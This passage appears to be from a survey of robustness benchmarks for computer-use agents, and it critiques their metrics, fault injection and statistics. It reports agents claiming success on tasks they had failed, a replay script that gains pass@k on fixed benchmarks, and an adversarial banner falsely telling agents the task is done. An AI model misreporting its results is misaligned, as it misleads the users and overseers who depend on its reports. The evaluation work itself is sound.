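Agents also reported success on tasks they had failed. They did this on clean websites and more often under perturbation, with up to 5.3 claimed successes for each real one. That ratio exaggerates the change in the agent's judgement, because it rises whenever real successes become rare. Suppose an agent claims 60 successes on the 149 clean tasks, of which 40 are real, and 40 under perturbation, of which 8 are real. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 5, but the share of failed tasks it reports as successful rises only from 18% (20 of 109) to 23% (32 of 141). A suite should report that share as well.

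Yin and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of their six main agents had failed between 54% and 85% of the perturbed runs it declared finished. In one especially harmful perturbation, the server reports that it has saved a change when it has saved nothing, sometimes with a green "Saved" message on the page. The agent can find out only by checking again, and agents failed 70% of the runs with this fault. The suites differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but agents seem to cope much better with a click that visibly does nothing than with one that wrongly appears to have worked.

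### What the human baseline establishes

The students' perfect scores show that each perturbed task can be completed. Their step counts also help check the settings. If every action fails with probability 0.35, each takes 1/0.65, or about 1.54, attempts on average, so a seven-step task should take about 10.8 steps. The students needed 10.3, close to what we would expect if they clicked again after each failure and perhaps a few steps, such as scrolling, could not fail.

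By the same arithmetic, an agent that makes no mistakes on a seven-action task and retries every failed action would finish within 15 steps 96% of the time, but within 10 steps only 51% of the time. A suite that combined StressWeb's failure probability with a 10-step limit would therefore fail a perfect agent on about half of such tasks.

A solvability check with people can miss tasks that require a mouse action the agent lacks. The example actions in StressWeb's published prompt include clicking, typing and keyboard shortcuts, but not double-clicking. The printed list is abridged, so the full version may include it. Without a double-click action, an agent would have to send two single clicks, and the browser normally wouldn't treat them as a double click because the model would spend seconds computing between them.

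The scores suggest that the agents had some way to double-click. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 10.5 points higher with the notice on the page than without it, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10.1 points higher. The notice would be of little use to an agent that could not follow it. Still, the check should use the agent's own actions, for instance through a script that completes each task using only those actions. Yin and colleagues list a double-click among their agents' actions, so the agents in BreakingWeb could double-click.

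A perfect human score is also a poor guide to how hard the perturbations are. Bai and colleagues don't report how many students took part or whether the same students met the double-click rule repeatedly. If they did, they could have learned the rule on one task and used it on the next, whereas the agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones.

BreakingWeb's human study addresses this more directly. People passed 76.4% of 140 tasks on their first attempt with the unmodified websites and 66.4% with a perturbation. On an immediate second attempt, they passed 80.7% and 75.0%. A single success by anyone shows that a task is solvable, but estimating how hard it is for a newcomer requires first-attempt results that include failures.

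### The double-click rule

Whether the double-click rule is a fair perturbation matters a good deal, because the two settings that use it account for 62% of all the points the models lost across the six perturbations. Without them, the average loss per setting falls from 13.5 points to 7.7. The ranking also changes: Claude Opus 4.5 comes third when averaged over all six perturbed settings, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but falls to fifth, behind both, when the double-click settings are excluded.

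The double-click rule leaves the user's instruction and the success criterion unchanged, as a perturbation should. Yin and colleagues also require that an agent be able to detect the change and recover from it, and that the change correspond to something that goes wrong on real websites. An agent can detect the double-click rule from the selection mark and recover by using a double-click action.

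How realistic the double-click rule is depends on the control. In Google Drive, a click selects a file and a double click opens it, so the rule would be ordinary in StressWeb's cloud file manager. It would be very strange on a link or a "Submit" button, where web users expect one click to be enough. Clicking twice on "Place order" can produce two orders, so it is sensible for an agent to hesitate before double-clicking such a button.

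Bai and colleagues argue that real websites often have implicit or unconventional interaction rules, and that agents should learn from feedback. That is reasonable to test, and 92 identical clicks are clearly a failure. But the test measures whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar rule, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent will fail on the websites people use. A suite would do best to measure this rule separately, and to keep ordinary double-click controls such as file lists apart from buttons and links.

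An agent that reads the notice no longer has to discover the rule and only has to follow it. GLM-4.6V gained 0.3 points from the notice and Qwen3-VL-235B gained 1.7, far less than Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Working out the rule was evidently not the only obstacle for the two weaker models.

### Network and server faults in WAREX

StressWeb's failed actions don't include faults between the browser and the server. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) introduced a tool to add such faults to existing web benchmarks. Bai and colleagues wrongly describe WAREX as an analysis of repeated runs with no means of changing the environment. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes it as injecting faults through a proxy.

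WAREX uses a proxy, a program that passes traffic between a browser and a website. The proxy decrypts the agent's request, forwards it to the website over a separate encrypted connection, and either delivers the reply unchanged or replaces it with a fault. This requires no changes to the agent or the benchmark, and it works with websites whose code is secret. As a control, Kara and colleagues ran the agents through the proxy with no faults. The agents succeeded about as often as without the proxy, but runs took roughly 10% longer.

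The tests used three everyday faults. A network error delays the page by ten seconds and then shows an error page. A server error returns HTTP 500, the standard code for an internal failure. The third delays the page's JavaScript by ten seconds, so some buttons or images are missing or broken. In each case, a person would probably refresh the page.

All the agents below ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and each benchmark used a different agent framework. The figures are task success rates in percent. "Told to refresh" means the prompt advised the agent to reload the page after a temporary error.

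| | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to about three under either fault, because agents declared the task impossible instead of trying again. The advice to refresh recovered almost the whole loss on WebVoyager. There the agent was able to recover and merely hadn't thought of reloading. On REAL, the advice made no real difference to network errors, since 4.5% and 3.6% of its 112 tasks are five tasks and four. (The text of the paper puts the gain for server errors on WebVoyager at 0.25%, which does not fit the rise from 30% to 41% in its table.)

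The JavaScript delays tested the library used to control the browser as well as the model. Agents using Playwright did notably worse once delays exceeded five seconds, while those using Selenium coped with delays of up to about thirty seconds. A comparison of two models under slow loading should therefore use the same library for both.

WAREX users can make a fault occur at a particular address, on the first visit, on every k-th visit or at random moments. This choice determines whether the task remains solvable. An agent can recover by refreshing if only the first visit to a page fails, but it can never load the page if every visit fails.

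How often faults occur and which kinds occur are separate settings. StressWeb uses a single failure probability for its failed actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which tests agents that call other programs directly, specifies a mixture of faults: 30% timeouts, 25% HTTP 500 errors, 20% rate limits, 15% network failures and 10% damaged or missing data. A mixture is closer to real use, but the suite must then record which fault each run received. Otherwise, an agent that waits before retrying and one that retries immediately may look equally robust.

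In the later journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on recorded recoveries from such faults. Its error recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms. So agents can learn to recover from these faults, although a relative gain of that size could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 94%.

Liu and colleagues built AgentHeal to test agents on permanent barriers, such as a paywall or a deleted page. Average success fell from 89.4% without a barrier to 43.7% with one. The agent should look for a legitimate copy elsewhere instead of retrying, say so if it used a different version, and report the barrier if there is no substitute. Because an honest report of failure can count as success, AgentHeal needs different scoring from a suite of temporary faults, where the agent is supposed to finish the original task.

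## OpenApps and DigiWorld: apps generated in many versions

AgentHijack and StressWeb disturb a working environment. Another approach is to build apps whose appearance and contents are set by parameters, and give the agent the same task in many versions. A calendar in dark mode, or one with fifty appointments instead of three, still works normally. If an agent does worse in one of these versions, it depended on how another version looked or what it contained.

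Generating apps in many versions makes the clean run harder to define. The default version of a calendar is only the one its designers wrote first, so it is a less obvious baseline than a desktop without a subtitle. Researchers therefore look at how much results vary across versions, as well as how far they fall from a baseline.

Two teams, both mainly at Meta, built suites of this kind. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced six small apps that run in a browser in *OpenApps*. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) introduced DigiWorld, which has 15 larger apps for Android phones, in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

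### Six apps defined by text files

OpenApps consists of a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor, all written in Python. Each app reads its settings from YAML files. Some settings control appearance, such as colours, fonts, text size and spacing. Others hold the app's contents, such as each calendar event's date, description and location. A researcher who wants a dark calendar with long event descriptions can edit the YAML files without changing the code.

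Because the files describe the whole starting state, every run can begin from a fresh copy. One instance of the apps needs only a single processor and less than 10 MB of memory, while Ullrich and colleagues say some of WebArena's website clones are over 100 GB each. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a packaged version that starts the apps inside a container.

The main experiment used eight versions, including the default. Three change the appearance, with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read script font. Four change the contents, with German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions or adversarial ones, such as a banner stating that the task is already complete. The banner resembles an attack, though its text is the same for every agent. Each version applies to all six apps at once.

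The fifteen tasks take only a few steps each, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or forwarding a message. Ullrich and colleagues kept them simple so that changes in success would come from the app version rather than task difficulty.

An agent earns a reward of 1 if the complete state of the apps matches the target state, and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent asked to delete one event fails if it also deletes another, though it would pass a check of only whether the requested event was gone.

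Ullrich and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials with seven agents, all based on models that newer ones now outperform. Most agents received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, which browsers generate to list a page's elements as text for screen readers. UI-TARS-1.5-7B received only the screenshot.

### How far success varied

These are success rates in percent, averaged over all fifteen tasks, for four of the models:

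| | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75 | 78 | 41 | 21 |
| Black and white | 77 | 82 | 42 | 29 |
| Dark theme | 69 | 81 | 5 | 12 |
| Script font | 76 | 84 | 43 | 23 |
| German | 82 | 79 | 42 | 2 |
| Long descriptions | 78 | 82 | 19 | 12 |
| Misleading descriptions | 75 | 79 | 23 | 7 |
| Adversarial descriptions | 75 | 81 | 23 | 2 |

Ullrich and colleagues report as their main result that Kimi-VL-3B's average success across all tasks ranged from 63% to 4%. Their table gives a range of 29% to 2%. The main figures are higher because they exclude every task that the model failed in all eight versions. Dividing 29 by 63 suggests that about seven of the fifteen tasks remained.

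The filter excludes tasks that a model never solves because they cannot show whether the version matters. But it also increases the swing from 27 points to 59 and leaves each model with a different set of tasks. A suite that filters should publish the swing both with and without the filter.

The two strongest models' scores varied little between versions. GPT-4o stayed between 78% and 84%, with its lowest score in the default version. These scores also show that most tasks remained solvable in every version, which OpenApps doesn't check separately. None of the six models in the published tables ever duplicated a calendar event in the default version, and we can't tell from the results whether that task is hard or broken.

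Ullrich and colleagues also point to large swings on single tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet forwarded a message successfully in 20% of runs with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions. These success rates seem to be based on only a handful of runs per version. If an agent succeeds half the time in every version and is run four times in each of eight versions, there is a 15% chance that its measured success rates will range from 0% to 100%. Such a range is even more likely to appear if researchers pick out the task with the widest one.

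UI-TARS-1.5-7B's fall from 41% to 5% in the dark theme is too large and consistent to dismiss in this way. The cause seems to be the combination of theme and resolution. In a separate test of screen sizes, the same model scored 6% in the dark theme at 1920 × 1080, 61% at 1280 × 720 and 47% at 480 × 320. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme has lower contrast, but a problem caused by contrast alone should not disappear at smaller screen sizes. A suite that changed only the theme or only the resolution could have missed this failure.

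### Loops and invented actions

The app version also affected how agents behaved. Ullrich and colleagues define a loop as a stretch of actions made up entirely of one repeated sequence, such as clicking the same element again and again. UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged about 2.2 loops per run in the dark theme and 1.2 in the default version. Across agents, failed runs averaged 1.5 loops and successful runs averaged 0.2. Loops may cause some of those failures, but runs that are already failing also tend to last longer, which leaves more time for loops to occur.

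Agents sometimes tried actions that did not exist or gave real ones impossible arguments. GPT-4o never did this in the default version, but averaged 0.07 invalid actions per run with adversarial descriptions. Kimi-VL-3B's average rose from 0.01 to 0.21.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B had far more invented actions, from 0.71 per run in the dark theme to 2.60 with adversarial descriptions. (That is a 3.7-fold difference, although Ullrich and colleagues write that the model was five times more likely to invent actions.) However, its most common invalid actions included "finished()" and "wait()", which are normal commands for this model. OpenApps uses different commands, and its translation apparently missed some of the model's. The count may have been lowest in the dark theme because the model rarely got far enough there to issue "finished()". Counts of invented actions should exclude commands that the agent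 learned in training but the test program doesn't accept.

Ullrich and colleagues also counted how often an agent opened an app that had nothing to do with the task. For Qwen2.5-VL, this rose from 3% of runs in the default version to 40% with long descriptions. Its success rate also rose, from 8% to 14%, despite these detours. Detours still add time and expense, and the success rate alone would not show them.

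### Comparing spread within and across versions

Ullrich and colleagues measure how much of an agent's inconsistency on a task comes from the app version. They divide the standard deviation of the agent's rewards over repeated runs in one version by the standard deviation of its rewards from all versions pooled together. A ratio close to 1 means that changing the version adds almost no spread, while a ratio close to 0 means that nearly all the spread comes from the version.

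Every reward is 0 or 1, so an agent with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Suppose four agents each attempt a task four times in a light version and four times in a dark one, with the light version as the fixed app:

| | Light | Dark | Deviation within light | Deviation across both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent B | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
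| Agent C | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Agent D | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.15 |

Agents A and C behave as intended. Agent B loses two thirds of its successes in the dark version and still gets a ratio of 0.87, which looks close to unaffected. Agent D has a ratio above 1 because it succeeds every time in the dark version. Its ratio would be 0 if the dark version were the fixed app instead, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of default.

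For Kimi-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the deviation across versions was often more than twice the deviation within one, so the ratio of within to across was below 0.5. Agent B's large loss produces a ratio of 0.87, so a ratio below 0.5 indicates a strong effect. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that testing in a single version makes agents look more consistent than they are, and the data for these three models support that conclusion.

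The variance across all runs is the average variance within versions plus the variance of the versions' success rates. For Agent B, that is 0.25 = 0.1875 + 0.0625, so differences between versions account for a quarter of the variance. This share is the same whichever version is the default.

Neither number is informative without the success rate. In a smaller test, Ullrich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add items to a to-do list with different fonts, colours and languages. In all ten settings, it succeeded every time with the accessibility tree and failed every time with screenshots alone. Both agents were perfectly consistent, and the ratio is undefined for both because it divides zero by zero.

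### DigiWorld and the five PRISM principles

D'Oro and colleagues wanted larger apps, more independent changes and a check on every combination. They summarise what a good test environment needs in five principles, whose initials spell PRISM, and rate existing benchmarks against them. These are their ratings for three of the suites:

| Principle | Requirement | OSWorld | OpenApps | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
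| Privileged verification | The evaluator reads the software's internal state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic environments | Apps look and work like real ones and are as complex | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Integrity-checked configurations | A program checks that each configuration is possible, consistent and not already solved | Partly | No | Yes |
| Sandboxed execution | Nothing depends on outside services, and every run can start from the same state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
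| Multifactorial variability | Several features vary independently, such as data and appearance | No | Yes | Yes |

The rating for OSWorld's sandboxing is generous, given Epoch AI's finding that about 10% of its tasks rely on live web data.

DigiWorld's apps cover email, messaging, banking, shopping, music, travel and similar uses. Each app keeps its data in a local database and its current screen in a separate file, so the test program can set both before a run. DigiWorld has 387 scenarios, or task templates, such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". Of these, 83 combine several steps from simpler tasks. Filling in the templates produces over 4,300 task instances.

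Four features, which D'Oro and colleagues call axes, can vary:

| Axis | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The details of the task | Send $50 or send $200 |
| Data profile | The contents of the database | 3 contacts or 50 contacts |
| Theme | Colours, fonts and spacing | Light or dark |
| Starting screen | Where the app is when the agent begins | Home page or settings page |

Each app in DigiWorld has about ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting screens. Combined with 4,300 instances, these give over 3.2 million configurations. The total would be around 4.3 million if every combination worked, but some instances are impossible with some profiles.

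Changing the instance changes the user's instruction, so only the other three axes are perturbations in the strict sense. A new data profile doesn't change the instruction but may change the correct answer. For example, the answer to "Find the most recent transaction" depends on the account history, so the evaluator looks it up in the database for each run. For tasks that change the database, such as sending an email, the evaluator compares the database before and after the run.

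The published data cover about 19,500 configurations in total across three models, so each model was tested on roughly 0.2% of the 3.2 million available. The large number is useful because developers cannot prepare an agent for every configuration, and researchers can keep sampling new ones for testing.

### Checking configurations by program

People can inspect a few dozen altered websites by hand, as Wu and colleagues did for RealGUINoise, but they can't inspect millions of configurations. D'Oro and colleagues instead use three automatic checks before running any agent.

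The coherence check makes the task's data fit the profile. Many tasks need records that a profile lacks, such as an email for the agent to answer. The scenario supplies these records with placeholders, which the program fills from the profile's database. For example, an email from "a work contact" gets the name of someone the user knows. A new payment can get a date halfway through the existing history, so it does not stand out at the top of the list.

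The feasibility check tests whether the profile meets the task's requirements. A rule can require a minimum number of records, a minimum number that meet several conditions, a sufficient balance or a maximum number of records. A profile with $30 in its wallet passes for "Send $20 to Alice" but fails for "Send $50 to Alice". A task that adds a saved address might require fewer than three existing ones, because the app can store only three. The program also derives rules from the placeholders. For example, if a task refers to the user's first room in the smart-home app, the profile must contain at least one room. The check produces a list of compatible profiles for each instance.

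The triviality check runs the evaluator on each profile's starting state. If the evaluator reports success, the program excludes that profile for that task, because an agent could pass by doing nothing. For example, if the task is to switch off the kitchen light, the program excludes any profile in which the light is already off.

In a talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro compares this process to a compiler that combines a template, its evaluator and its data, and rejects combinations that do not fit together. Like a compiler, which accepts well-formed programs that do the wrong thing, the process can accept flawed tasks. The published checks examine pairs of instances and data profiles, but not whether a button is legible in a given theme or whether the agent can get back from a given starting screen. A missing rule can also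 let an impossible task through.

A task can count as verified without anyone completing it. StressWeb had students attempt its tasks, which provided stronger evidence but for far fewer cases. A designer could combine the two methods by running the automatic checks on every task and having people or scripts complete a random sample that includes every theme and starting screen.

### A script that never looks at the screen

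DigiWorld's variety also guards against memorised solutions. To show the problem, D'Oro and colleagues recorded a successful run for each task a leading model had solved. They then built a "replay agent", a script of about 1 MB that repeats the recorded clicks and keystrokes without receiving a screenshot. The recordings came from Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld and DigiWorld, and from Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld, a phone benchmark. The figures are success rates in percent.

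| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 70.6 | 32.7 | 45.7 |
| Replay agent | 71.1 | 41.5 | 6.9 |

The MobileWorld results cover 96 of its 201 tasks, because the others either had faults or needed services the team could not run reliably. On DigiWorld, the configuration changed between recording and replay. The replayed script still completed some simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the right button stays in the same place. It failed almost completely on tasks that depended on the data, such as searching or filtering.

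The results on fixed environments follow from a short proof. Suppose a model solves task i with probability pᵢ, and researchers run it k times independently. All k runs fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the researchers record at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. If the environment always starts in the same state and reacts in the same way, replaying a successful recording always works. The script that replays it therefore solves the task with exactly this probability, and the average over all tasks is pass@k by definition.

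A model that solves one task 90% of the time and another 20% of the time has an average success rate of 55%. After five runs of each task, the chance of having recorded a success is almost 100% for the first and 67% for the second, so the script's expected score is about 84%. With more runs, the expected score approaches 100%, provided the model has some chance of solving every task.

The proof assumes perfect repetition, but real benchmarks only come close to it. On OSWorld, the script gained only half a point, or about two tasks. One would expect a larger gain from several recorded runs per task, so either the team recorded few runs or some replays failed because of timing or changed web pages.

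The experiment shows that a fixed benchmark cannot distinguish memory from skill. D'Oro and colleagues go too far when they infer that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. Claude Opus 4.6 had no recording to follow when it scored 70.6%, and the experiment does not show that it had memorised anything. The difficulty of telling memory from skill matters most for agents whose developers trained them on the same tasks, as TMLR Group may have done with AgentHijack-Agent.

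A perturbation can lower the replay agent's score only if it changes which actions are needed, as a different starting screen or a longer contact list does. The replay agent is a script that never receives the screenshot, so if a subtitle or a red star were drawn on the screenshot, the agent would keep its full score and appear robust.

Changing the environment at random on every run would make the script fail, but it would also make results hard to reproduce. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends seeded randomisation, in which a stored number determines all the random choices. Researchers can then recreate any configuration exactly and still test agents on new ones.

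D'Oro and colleagues also object to pass@k on practical grounds, because an assistant that sends the wrong email on its first attempt can't undo that by succeeding on a later one. Pass@k can still show whether an agent can complete a task at all, but it should not replace the success rate of a single attempt.

### How much each axis shifts the result

In April 2026, D'Oro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on DigiWorld. Claude and Gemini scored about the same and GPT-5.4 clearly lower. (Their confidence intervals account for the grouping of tasks into apps and scenarios.)

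To isolate an axis, they compared pairs of configurations that differed only on that axis. For example, two configurations might have the same instance, data and starting screen, but one would use a light theme and the other a dark theme. They then averaged the absolute difference in success rate over all pairs. Across the three models and four axes, this average ranged from 9 to 21 percentage points.

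For Claude Opus 4.6, the average shift was 18.6 points for the instance, 17.1 for the data, 16.1 for the theme and 14.4 for the starting screen. Changing the theme shifted the result by about 31 points in the video app but 5 in QwikShop, one of the shopping apps. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that varied only one axis would miss much of the instability.

These figures count improvements and declines alike, so a large shift is not necessarily a loss. They also include random variation between runs. If an agent succeeds half the time in any theme and is run three times in each of two themes, its success rate will differ between them by an average of 31 percentage points from chance alone. With twenty runs in each, the average difference is still about 13 points. The paper reports 20 runs per configuration in the main protocol but 3 in the appendix on calibration.

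In that appendix, D'Oro and colleagues attribute most of the variation to chance. Within a scenario, the success rates of different configurations had a standard deviation of about 0.19, and they estimate that only 0.05 reflects a real effect of the configuration. But they put the deviation expected from chance alone at 0.28, which is more than the total observed. They seem to have calculated the 0.28 from an average success rate, although most configurations had rates of 0% or 100%, where chance causes less variation. The real effect could therefore be well above 0.05.

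A useful control would be to split the runs of a single configuration into two halves and compute the shift between them. The configuration is the same in both halves, so their average shift is due to chance. Only the excess over that average would count as an effect of the theme or the data.

### Control and scale against realism

Purpose-built apps let researchers change one feature, keep everything else the same and check the outcome in the database. This is rarely possible with commercial software. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how advertisements, recommendations and account histories can change a live phone app between two attempts at the same task. To remove this variation, the team built simulated versions of 17 well-known apps, including WhatsApp, Amazon and YouTube.

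Simulation also removes some of the difficulty. Feng and colleagues reproduced the parts of each app that their tasks need, which can give an agent fewer ways to go wrong than in the original. OpenApps is simpler still, with tasks that need only a few steps. When Ullrich and colleagues tried ten longer tasks across several apps, GPT-4o's average reward was 0.22 even with the accessibility tree. They ran these tasks only in the default version, so OpenApps provides little evidence of how changes to apps affect longer tasks.

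The kind of variation is also limited. OpenApps can generate thousands of calendars, but they are all the same calendar with different colours, fonts, spacing and contents. Ullrich and colleagues point out that users can choose among dozens of calendar apps. Those apps also differ in where they put the button for a new event, what they call it and how many screens the user has to go through. An agent could therefore be unaffected by every theme in OpenApps and still fail in an unfamiliar app.

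DigiWorld has richer apps than OpenApps, and its starting screens at least vary the route to the goal. D'Oro and colleagues rate DigiWorld fully realistic and OpenApps only partly so, because OpenApps' apps are purpose-built and not copies of real products. But they also describe DigiWorld's apps as purpose-built, so by their own rule DigiWorld earns the full rating only if its apps count as close copies of commercial ones, and no comparison with real apps supports that.

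Realistic copies of apps are getting easier to build. *MyPCBench* (2026) contains 17 working clones of consumer websites, written with the coding agent Claude Code and backed by a total of 226 database tables. They include an airline site that issues boarding passes and a restaurant service with 4,128 reservation slots. Designers who build apps this way can include style and data parameters from the start.

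There is some evidence that skills transfer from synthetic apps to real ones. In *SoftwareGym* (2026), training on recorded runs from 182 generated apps raised a model's pass@3 on OSWorld from 41.39% to 56.97%, although the training data included none of OSWorld's apps or tasks. This supports using such apps to train agents, but it does not establish that an agent that struggles with a dark theme in OpenApps will struggle with dark mode in a commercial calendar.

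An intermediate option is to vary the surroundings of real software. *DeskForge* (2026), a system for producing training data, starts real desktop applications with different contents, window arrangements and screen resolutions. Its seven appearance presets, some resembling Windows or macOS, change the buttons and icons as well as the background. The researcher cannot rearrange an application's menus, but the application keeps its full complexity. Applying the same change of theme to real software and to a purpose-built copy would show whether an agent's drop in performance on the copy predicts its drop on the real software.

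## D-GARA and EnvOS: changes that arrive during the task

Some changes, such as a dark theme or a long contact list, are in place before the agent's first action. Pop-ups, crashes and revised records can arrive while the agent is working, so the designer also has to choose when they occur. If a disturbance always comes at the same step, as AgentHijack's accidental click does, it comes near the end of the task for an agent that needs few steps and near the start for one that needs many.

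A trigger based on the application's state avoids this. If a pop-up appears when the agent first opens a booking form, every agent encounters it at the same point in the work, whether it gets there at step 5 or step 15. But an agent that never opens the form won't encounter the pop-up, so the suite needs a rule for counting such runs.

Fixed timing still makes sense for events that have their own schedule. *EgoUseBench* (2026) combines browser tasks with first-person video, advancing eight seconds of footage per step. In one example, a follow-up request arrives at step 4, whatever the agent has done by then. This is realistic because people don't wait for an agent to reach a particular page before changing their minds, but it makes the score depend partly on how much work the agent has to undo.

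### Interruptions on a live phone

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *D-GARA*, used state-based triggers to interrupt agents on a simulated Android phone. Their benchmark has 152 tasks in eight apps, including the shopping app JD.com, the social network Weibo and the map app Amap. The interruptions fall into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wi-Fi disconnection, switch to mobile data | 42.8% |
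| System resources | Low battery, overheating | 28.3% |
| Disruption by the app | Update prompt, feedback form | 10.5% |
| App malfunction | Crash, freeze | 9.2% |
| Permissions | Request for access to the location | 9.2% |

Chen and colleagues write that these shares reflect how often users meet each problem, but they give no measurements.

Before each action, the framework reads the screen's XML layout, a text description of the elements on it, and checks it against a list of rules. The rule for Amap has four keywords, "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", and a threshold of 0.75, so the framework opens a dialog asking for access to the phone's location when at least three of the words are present. The rules are in configuration files, so researchers can add interruptions without changing the program.

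The dialogs come from a separate app that fills templates with the text for each interruption. Unlike AgentHijack's pop-ups, they are real windows that the agent can tap. If the agent accepts the location request, the framework takes it to the settings page, and if it refuses, the framework closes Amap. Either way, the agent has to return to the task.

Keywords identify a screen only approximately. Another page with three of the four words would also trigger the rule, and an app update that renamed two of the tabs would disable it. The rule printed in the paper also doesn't limit how many times the dialog can appear. An agent that closes the dialog and later returns to the same page meets the condition again, so unless the code sets a limit elsewhere, some agents would be interrupted more often than others.

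The realism is also limited, since a low-battery warning made from a template can appear when the battery isn't low. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the Wi-Fi connection drops when the phone shows a message that it has. If it doesn't, the largest category mostly tests whether agents can handle a message about the network.

The framework judges success by checking the XML layout after every action. If the task is to like a video, the agent succeeds once the button's label is "Liked", whatever route it took. An agent that declares the task finished too early fails. People then review the automatic verdicts. The layout covers only the current screen, however, so an agent that liked two videos instead of one could pass. OpenApps would catch the extra like because it compares the complete state of its apps.

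### What the interruptions cost

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. Besides success rates, Chen and colleagues report a "robust success rate", the share of tasks solved without an interruption that the model also solved with one. Multiplying their percentages by the 152 tasks recovers the counts:

| | Solved without interruption | Solved with interruption | Solved in both | Robust success rate |
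|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 90 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 70 | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 56 | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 37 | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 36 | 39.6% |

The average success rate fell by 17.5 percentage points, from 8.6 for GPT-4o to 32.9 for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained to operate phones.

The robust success rate overstates the damage from interruptions because it counts every loss but no gains. With interruptions, GPT-4o failed 35 tasks it had solved without them, but it also solved 22 it had failed without them. An interruption can hardly make a task easier, so most of those 22 gains presumably reflect ordinary variation between runs, which must also account for some of the 35 losses. The effect of the interruptions is much clearer for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which had 55 losses and only 5 gains.

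Many interruptions include a button that dismisses them, such as "Close" beside "Install Now". In a further test, Chen and colleagues removed that button, so the agent had to install the update and then return to its task. The robust success rate fell from 96.2% with both buttons to 41.3% with one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 82.4% to 9.3% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B. Returning to a task after a step like this seems to be much harder than dismissing a window. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the two conditions probably covered different tasks. The two percentages for each model don't match the same number of tasks. Qwen's, for example, match 25 of 26 and 26 of 63.

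An agent can also recover from a crash without redoing the work it lost. In one recorded run, GPT-4o noticed that the app had closed, reopened it and went back to the search page. Its action history showed that it had already typed the search term, so it pressed the search button without typing the term again. By then the box contained a recommended term instead.

### What recorded screens leave out

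Such a failure can occur only in an environment that reacts to the agent. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead tested agents on recorded screens. Its 5,318 tasks were collected from people using 392 websites and Windows programs. Of these tasks, 200 contain one of seven anomalies: a failed action, a login page, a captcha, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a slow page or a lost connection.

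At each step the model receives the instruction, the recorded screenshot and a history of its own predictions, and must choose an action and a screen position. The next screenshot comes from the recording even if the model clicked the wrong button. A task counts as solved only if every action and position matches the one annotated sequence.

For an advertisement, the agent must report the pop-up to a human and then close it. An agent that only closes it fails, although most users would prefer not to hear about every advertisement. For a captcha or a login page, the agent only has to report the problem, which is a more sensible requirement.

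UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 21.61% of the normal tasks and 4.73% of the abnormal ones. CogAgent-9B, another model trained for interfaces, solved 14.38% and 2.14%. The general-purpose models solved almost nothing in either setting because they rarely located the right element, so their results are weak evidence of how anomalies affect them. GPT-4o still chose the right action in 55.07% of the abnormal steps, against 56.26% of the normal ones. The normal and abnormal sets also contain different tasks, so the abnormal ones may be harder for reasons other than the anomalies. Their annotations also often include an extra report that the agent has to match.

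A recording keeps the timing consistent, since every agent meets the anomaly on exactly the same screen. Runs are also cheap and easy to repeat. But a recording cannot show the consequences of the agent's response. When a login page appeared on the classified-ads site 58.com, UI-TARS chose to click "58.com" again. Yang and colleagues write that this would cause an endless loop of redirections, but they had to infer this because the recording moves on whatever the agent does. They acknowledge that a recording allows only one route, and they plan a version in which agents act in simulated environments.

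### EnvOS: facts that change while the agent works

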